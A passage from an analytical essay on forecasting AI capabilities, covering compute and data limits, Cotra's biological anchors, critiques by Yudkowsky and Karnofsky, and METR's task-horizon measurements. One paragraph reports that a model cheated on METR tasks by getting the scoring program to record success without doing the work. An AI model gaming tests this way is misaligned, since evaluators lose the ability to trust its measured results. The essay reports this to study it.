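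| GPT-5.2 | little different from GPT-4 | Large gains, almost all from post-training and reasoning |
| GPT-5.3 and later | falling again | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | close to 0.82, by Microsoft's comparison | |
| A later model, unnamed | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, though Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

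If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models assign to the right token rose from 37 percent with GPT-3.5 to 40 percent with GPT-4 and 47 percent at a loss of 0.76. It would reach about 50 percent in the range Pachocki anticipates. These losses were measured on code, which is much more repetitive and easier to predict than general text, so they aren't comparable with Chinchilla's loss of nearly 2 on general text.

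The series appears to support both sides of the slowdown debate. For almost three years after GPT-4, the base models behind OpenAI's products hardly improved. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose score Mowshowitz notes is similar to GPT-5.5's. Then the loss fell sharply. He calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, and the graph has a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

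Mowshowitz reports that Ord worries the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI had kept only a small amount of text out of training.

Another possible distortion comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with about 100,000 possible tokens, and GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger set allows longer tokens, which leave more to predict at each step. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's loss on it is 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 900 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well will have a loss of 910 ÷ 900, or 1.01 per token, and will wrongly look worse than GPT-4. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the flat stretch may hide some real progress. But the tokenizer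 changed well before GPT-5.3, so it doesn't explain the later fall.

The choice of test text could explain some of the fall. Developers now train models on a lot of code because customers want help with programming, and a model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better even if it has learned nothing about history or chemistry. Pachocki admits the choice of dataset matters and says predicting code is a poor measure of the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

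Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, using the same tokenizer, and put this in the same range as the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. This is only a partly independent check, because Microsoft has long had access to OpenAI's technology. Other laboratories use different tokenizers, and Suleyman suggests that they may have to report the error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

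Even if the fall is real, it is hard to say how much it explains. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that the breakthroughs began once it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Mowshowitz objects that everything about these models improves over time, so the loss and the mathematics could improve together without one causing the other. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. A low score also does not guarantee a better product. Mowshowitz later judged in thezvi that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

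Pachocki makes a bold forecast about when the loss will drop from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what abilities this will bring. The drop is about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He adds that as models approach the unknown minimum set by the randomness of the text, the loss will fall more slowly but each small drop will mean a larger gain in intelligence. This resembles Gwern's claim that the last bits are deepest. It might be true, but until someone estimates the minimum, a flattening curve could mean either that models are close to a large gain or that they have stopped improving.

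The series is strong evidence that pretraining was not exhausted in 2024. It is weaker evidence that more compute is enough, because Pachocki doesn't separate the effect of investment in compute from that of long-term research. He credits the two together with most of the steep drop in 2026, and automation with a smaller part. He proposes that companies agree on levels of loss they won't go below until they can monitor their models better. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he has not settled what the safety milestones would be or who would enforce them.

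### Power and chips

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four possible bottlenecks would allow by 2030.

| Bottleneck | What they expected by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
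| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the network | Each training step takes longer in a bigger model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

In "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chips as the tightest limits. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training, which is roughly the factor by which GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

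Companies have built enough computing capacity to make this plausible. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, puts xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. An H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment need about 1,400 watts, so a site that size could run about 676,000 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a 100-day run. Newer chips do more computation per watt and might double that total.

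So one existing site could handle a training run over a hundred times the size of GPT-4's, and the 2030 estimate requires almost another hundredfold increase. GPT-4 finished training in 2022, so 2026 is about halfway to 2030 both in years and in multiples of compute, and construction is roughly on schedule. The second half will be harder because a hundredfold increase from one gigawatt can't come from power alone. It would also require much more efficient chips, longer runs and several large sites working together. The 2030 figure estimates what companies could train, but they may prefer to use the same chips to serve customers.

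Local opposition could slow the construction of AI data centres. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

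Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, and at the usual six operations per parameter per token, the best run on *D* tokens needs 6 × (*D*/20) × *D*, or 0.3*D*², operations. The estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens would therefore support a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times that stock. If developers follow the old recipe, text is a tighter limit than power or chips, which supports Sutskever's worry.

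Developers have several ways around the limited supply of text. Images, audio and video add a lot of data, though it is unclear how much they improve a model's reasoning. Models can write training text for other models. Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers rather than more text. Developers can also make better use of the text they have, and the 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss suggests that someone has found a way to improve prediction without another internet's worth of text.

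Forecasts of when training text will run out have also changed before. In a 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to be used up before 2026. They later revised the forecast, partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to work well and models could learn from the same text several times.

### The Stanford report and the question of money

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Twelve experts led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge published its third report on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin's summary, scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but new, high-quality data is now scarce and compute for the best models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms,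 smaller models and more time to reason.

That is a good description of how OpenAI got from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. It looks dated for late 2026, because OpenAI published its loss figures twelve days later, and they show pretraining improving faster than it had for years. The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Better algorithms are also a poor reason to expect less scaling, since getting more from each chip makes chips more worth buying. And "more time to reason" means more inference compute, so part of what the panel expects to replace scaling is itself a form of scaling.

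The panel has better support for its claim that "AI is not yet paying its way". It points out that the effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, although investment in chips and data centres has passed that of earlier booms. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported a 77 percent increase over the year before. The four companies can't keep up that growth for long, whatever the models can do, because two more years of it would bring their spending to about $2.3 trillion in 2028, or roughly 7 percent of the American economy.

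Prices are another reason for caution. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which thezvi quotes, calculated that Anthropic's $200-a-month Claude Ultra plan lets a subscriber use up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at the rates developers pay. Anthropic may still not be losing money on the plan, because developers pay more than the computing costs and few subscribers reach the limit. But the discount makes it hard to tell how much customers would pay for AI at full price, and investors are betting hundreds of billions of dollars a year that they will pay enough. If investors lose patience, spending could stop growing well before the power or the chips run out.

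## How were compute trends turned into forecasts of dangerous AI?

Forecasters who use compute trends to predict when a powerful AI will arrive need to know how much compute it would take to build one and how fast the available compute is growing. They can measure past growth fairly easily, but they have to estimate the compute required because nobody has built such an AI. They have usually based that estimate on comparisons with the human brain.

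The roboticist Hans Moravec used compute trends to forecast human-level AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. By Yudkowsky's account in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec scaled up from the retina, whose workings scientists understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and human-level AI to appear at about the same time. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023.

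In 1988, Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a brain. Supercomputers passed his figure before 2010 without producing human-level AI. He had left out what it would take to train one. This was understandable at the time, because most AI programs did little learning, but a neural network is useless until it is trained.

### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", measured how fast training compute was growing. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Between the two systems, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled only about every two years, a pace that would have produced a sixfold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

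Most of the growth came from researchers spending more to run more chips at once, which couldn't go on for long. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and put the world's annual spending on hardware at $1 trillion. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million and that cost grew tenfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion in a little over five years, though falling chip prices would delay this somewhat. Ryan Carey, in a guest post for AI Impacts that July, also warned that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

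Epoch AI later found that the trend was probably already breaking when OpenAI published it. Researchers with more data put the doubling time from 2012 to 2022 at 5.7 months, or about fourfold growth a year. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by OpenAI's figures. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued, a run five years later would have used about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 1,500 times less.

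### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, combined compute trends with comparisons to the brain. She asked readers not to share her results widely, because they didn't represent Open Philanthropy's official view and might contain errors, but her draft became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. She estimated when some project could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that would count as transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. Her method had four steps:

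1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Reduce that figure each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Estimate how much compute the best-funded project could buy each year.
4. Calculate the probability, for each year, that the project could afford the training.

Step 1 is the hard one. Cotra made several estimates, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it:

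- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Cotra raised the result a good deal, partly because the things engineers build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.
- Three neural network anchors assume a model somewhat larger than the brain, and use scaling trends to estimate how much data it would need.
- The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation per second as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
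- The evolution anchor counts all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm.

The neural network anchors differ in their effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts text gets feedback at every word. For a model learning to run a company, it might take months to tell whether a change helped, so each training example takes far more compute. Her short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes of experience, her medium one from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and her long one from about 12 days to about 32 years. Each step up multiplies the training compute by about 300. She considered the horizon length her largest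 source of uncertainty.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a plain-language summary of Cotra's method, Karnofsky explains why the short horizon might be enough. A model that has learned to read an unfinished essay and write a good next sentence can write a whole essay by repeating the process, without practising on millions of complete essays. The compute needed for training therefore depends on whether the most important work, such as scientific research, breaks down into short tasks in the same way.

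For steps 2 and 3, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two or three years, and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

Her model gave a probability of about 8 percent that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. She chose 2050 as her median but moved it to 2040 in 2022, partly because she had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and that AI that automated AI research could bring about the rest.

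### Effective compute, worked through

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 10²⁷ FLOP, using algorithms that need a hundredth of the compute 2020 algorithms would need for the same result. The run's effective compute is 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses this measure to explain why Cotra's dates now look too late. He draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked the assumptions in Cotra's model and a later one by Davidson against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because actual compute alone grew about 3.6-fold and algorithms became about three times as efficient.

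The effect on the forecast is easy to calculate. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. A model at the middle of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor needs about 3 × 10³⁴, which is 3 × 10¹¹ times as much. At 3.6-fold a year, this takes log(3 × 10¹¹) ÷ log(3.6) years, or 20.6. At 10.7-fold it takes 11.2 years. The same calculation for each anchor gives these dates:

| Anchor | Compute needed, in FLOP | Cotra's weight | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
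|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Her dates were later than those in the slower column because she expected growth to slow. The later dates in the faster column may also be too early, because they assume that growth continues well past the limits on power and chips that Epoch AI expects for 2030.

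The evolution anchor requires ten trillion times as much compute as the lifetime anchor, but at the faster growth rate, compute grows from one to the other in only about 13 years. Even a huge error about the brain therefore moves the forecast date less than its size suggests. An error in the growth rate matters much more because it compounds every year.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra's most important error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Her main evidence came from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark like this one. She also admitted that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other. Alexander thinks even the image-recognition rate was too pessimistic, because researchers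 had already found most of the easy improvements on that task and there was much more room for progress at the frontier.

Anson Ho and colleagues made a more direct estimate for language models in 2024. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). In 2025 Epoch AI estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, also with a very wide range. Over five years, 2.8-fold growth compounds to about 170-fold and sixfold growth to about 7,800-fold, so a forecaster who treats either figure as settled will be far too confident about the date.

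The estimate by Ho's team implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main innovations on small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. From published work, they estimated that other innovations multiplied this gain by less than ten.

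They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extrapolated this to the largest models, they could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain, most of it from the switch to Transformers.

This finding undermines the usual way of calculating effective compute, which treats growth in compute and progress in algorithms as separate multipliers. If an algorithm's advantage is tenfold in a small run and a thousandfold in a huge one, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from bigger runs. If spending on compute stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too. The finding also makes it harder to say how much "2020 compute" a 2026 model is equivalent to, since the answer depends on the size of the run.

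### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought no correction to Cotra's figures would help. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. People can graph the available computing power, but he thought they knew almost nothing about the other two factors. The brain is one example of how much computing power evolution needed, and he saw no reason for engineers to need a similar amount.

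He compared the anchors to a forecast based on electricity. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently, so the brain's computation should not even be the centre of a wide range of guesses.

The comparison between compute and electricity goes too far. Experiments have shown that language models trained with more compute predict text better, whereas giving a computer more electricity does not by itself make it better at anything. But those experiments don't show how much compute produces human-level ability. Cotra had to estimate that amount from the brain, and Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against this part of her model.

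He also tested her assumption about algorithms against history. If better algorithms only halve the compute needed every two years or so, someone using only pre-Transformer techniques from 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. Someone using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to build a program that played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Yudkowsky found this very hard to believe. Gundlach's results support him, because they suggest that older methods fall further behind as compute grows.

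Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the anchors. Cotra reasoned that by the time somebody could afford to build transformative AI by brute force, somebody would probably have done so or found a cheaper method. She had not assumed that anyone would use brute force. On this view, the forecast is a rough upper bound on how long transformative AI will take, and a new idea would only bring the date forward.

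Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. The brute-force method gives an upper bound only if it works, and he suspected that a GPT model scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design would probably succeed, given decades to refine it, but neither could prove his case in 2021.

Karnofsky's defence is good, but it only supports using Cotra's work as an upper bound. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has to explain why a brain-sized model would fail even with enormous amounts of compute. But an upper bound doesn't give the most likely date. Cotra had offered her median as a rough central estimate, and Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against that use.

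He also mentioned Platt's law, a joke that people always predict AI will arrive in thirty years. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fits it exactly. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years away, and that other people who used her report had arrived at fifteen years or less. These different results show that Cotra didn't design the model to produce thirty years, but also how much its forecast depends on the person using it.

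### Aschenbrenner and the school ladder

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used earlier GPT models, rather than the brain, as the reference points for his forecast. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by about another half. Effective compute, which combines the two, was therefore growing about tenfold a year, very close to the figure Alexander reports.

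He estimated that GPT-4 had 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. He expected roughly five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, which he thought would bring a similar jump in ability. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his name for changes that let a model make better use of its ability, such as tools or time to reason. Together, he argued, these advances could plausibly produce AI that does the work of an AI researcher.

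The count is reasonable, though all the uncertainty about algorithms applies to it too. The school levels are the weak step in the argument, because they come from Aschenbrenner's impression of three models and don't fit those models well. GPT-4 knew more law and medicine than any high school student, but it also made mistakes that few students would make. One could equally call it a poor graduate student or a brilliant child with no memory, and each label would lead to a different prediction about its successor.

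Even if the labels were right, the method would still assume that each order of magnitude of compute adds the same amount of ability. The scaling laws don't support this, since they predict how well a model will predict text and don't measure ability in school years. Education doesn't provide a uniform scale of ability either. A high school student becomes a researcher by spending years on problems with no known answer, so there is little reason to expect that step to take as much additional compute as learning what schools teach.

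Unhobbling also makes the forecast hard to test. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that its products improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the base models hardly changed. Aschenbrenner can attribute those gains to unhobbling, but then his count of orders of magnitude did not predict them.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The forecasts have been more accurate about inputs than about dates. Cotra was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper. She also correctly expected bigger training runs to keep producing better models, which many people doubted in 2020. Aschenbrenner expected training compute to grow 100- to 1,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, and by September 2026 one data centre could handle a run more than 100 times the size of GPT-4's.

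The dates have less support. Alexander says that a median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters the observed growth rates. But Alexander's evidence for preferring 2030 is that it matches what people in the field now believe. Those people have seen the same trends, so their agreement is not an independent check, which only the arrival of the AI could provide.

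The lifetime anchor has already been partly tested. Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute passed the anchor's requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP around 2025, but AI has not yet changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Either the true requirement is higher, or compute was not the only thing missing. This barely affects Cotra's overall forecast, because she gave the anchor only 5 percent weight.

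Alexander also thinks events have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can now do tasks that take people hours and still isn't AGI. He seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Researchers now measure the length of task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs in order to learn from each training example. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now do hours of work, which suggests that training on short tasks prepares models for long ones better than she feared. That makes the anchors that require less compute more plausible.

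Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's estimate was probably too late and that a wide range of guesses can give false confidence. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates that many forecasters now give as their median. His own technical expectation has held up less well than this criticism. OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but their loss has fallen sharply since, and companies still build such models by training large neural networks with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters. This test isn't quite fair to him, because he was talking about the exact GPT design of 2021, and reinforcement learning has since added a good deal.

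### From a date to a danger

These forecasts support a limited version of the capability premise. AI could be able to overpower humanity within years if compute keeps growing and the amount required falls within the range of the anchors. Nobody knows whether it falls within that range, but the record since 2020 makes it hard to be confident that it doesn't. Cotra's old median is therefore not a good enough reason to put off all preparation until the 2050s.

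The forecasts provide no evidence that AI will have harmful aims or that people will misuse it. Two companies could each train a model with 10²⁹ FLOP, and the models could have very different goals and safeguards. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AI capable of causing a catastrophe by 2035, and a 10 percent chance that such an AI would cause one. Their estimate of the overall risk is 2 percent. If a compute forecast persuades them to raise the 20 percent to 60, that estimate rises to 6 percent, but the forecast gives them no reason to change the 10 percent.

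An early date could raise that 10 percent by leaving less time to find and correct harmful aims. The size of the increase depends on how long the safety work takes, which compute trends don't measure. OpenAI drew a suitably modest conclusion in 2018, when it argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress was enough reason to start addressing safety and malicious use.

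## What do trends in task length show, and how far can they be extended?

Compute forecasts depend on a guess about how much computing power a dangerous AI would need. METR, a nonprofit, avoids that guess by testing what AI models can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent task horizon. Researchers and investors now follow METR's chart of these horizons so closely that The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) repeats a half-serious claim that the chart is holding up the world's stock market.

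### How METR measures a task horizon

METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results:

1. It collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
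3. It gives each AI model tools, such as the ability to run code, and six attempts at every task.
4. It fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, or 80 percent for a stricter horizon.

David Rein, who works on the project, gave some examples in Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). One of the shortest tasks is to say which of a few files probably contains a password. A medium-length one is to write 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small table of data, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest is to repair a neural network after part of it has been scrambled, which takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours.

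The curve in step 4 has a simple formula. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours and *k* = 1, the chance is 50 percent on a 16-hour task, 80 percent on a 4-hour task and 20 percent on a 64-hour task.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

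The time a task takes people is a reasonable rough measure of one important ability in AI agents, carrying out many steps in sequence, but not of intelligence in general. Filan points out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do it about as fast as others multiply two-digit numbers, though the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein answers that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models could already answer science questions that few people can, yet they often failed at slightly complicated errands. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes this to agents having more trouble stringing many steps together than doing any one of them.

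### The measurements so far

The first five rows below come from METR (2026), which introduced an enlarged set of 228 tasks in January. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
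| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours |

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a work week.

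The growth rate depends on which models and tasks one includes:

- From 2019 onwards, the horizon doubled every 196 days. This figure joins the January results to older ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.
- From 2023 onwards, it doubled every 131 days on the January tasks. METR's earlier set of 170 tasks had given 165 days.
- From 2024 onwards, it doubled every 89 days on the January tasks and every 109 days on the earlier ones.
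- On the November tasks, it doubled about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal.

The recent trend is clearly faster than the long one, though the statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to discount some of the acceleration. He refitted METR's data and found that AI models do almost as well on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of that easier range between GPT-4o, at about 6 minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But this can't explain the later growth from one hour to about twelve within a year, a doubling roughly every three months.

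The recent horizons are very uncertain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the set gave little evidence of where its ability ends, and Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20 percent cut delays a forecast by less than six weeks.

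Cheating is a much bigger problem. A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended. In June 2026, METR's task-length estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Counting cheating as failure is better for judging whether the model can do the job. But finding and exploiting a flaw in a test is a skill that matters for safety, and the lower figure leaves it out.

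In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined a different weakness, METR's figures for how long tasks take people. These figures leave out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for those people raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. It could still be distorted if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, because METR would then have underestimated how long those tasks are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

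### Extending the line by hand

Suppose that GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026. A work year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so the horizon must double log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 times to reach a work year. This takes 502 days at 89 days per doubling, or 1,106 days at 196 days per doubling.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a work month (167 hours) | Horizon reaches a work year (2,000 hours) |
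|---|---|---|
| 89 days | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 196 days | October 2027 | September 2029 |

Changing the doubling time moves the later date by 20 months. A starting horizon that is 2.3 times too high moves it by only about three and a half months on the fastest trend and eight on the slowest. So the growth rate is the main thing to argue about, as it was for the compute forecasts.

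There are arguments for both slower and faster growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because, much as Ord argues, reinforcement learning will no longer be cheap to scale up. The November figures show no slowdown yet. Forecasters have also been too cautious before. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reviewed forecasts for the whole of 2026 a month after they were made and found those for software engineering much too conservative.

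### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a check

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check that doesn't rely on human timings. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each of many benchmarks and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit the models' scores. It can then place a new model on the same scale even if results are available for only some of the benchmarks.

OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a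 year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points.

These rates fit METR's trend well, but they are only partly independent evidence, because the rule of thumb comes from models METR had already measured. The index also relies mostly on tests with clear answers. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. We can say that a model scored higher than its predecessor, but not that it improved twice as much as the predecessor had. If Lewis is right, a straight line on either chart describes results on a set of tests, and claims that AI itself is "improving exponentially" need other support.

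### How "AI 2027" turned horizons into a date

The best-known forecast to use METR's data is "AI 2027", a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. Its first major milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineers, faster and at a cost that lets the company run many copies. One of the two methods behind the date worked roughly like this:

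1. Start from the 80 percent horizon of the best current model.
2. Guess how long the horizon must be before a model can do all of that coding.
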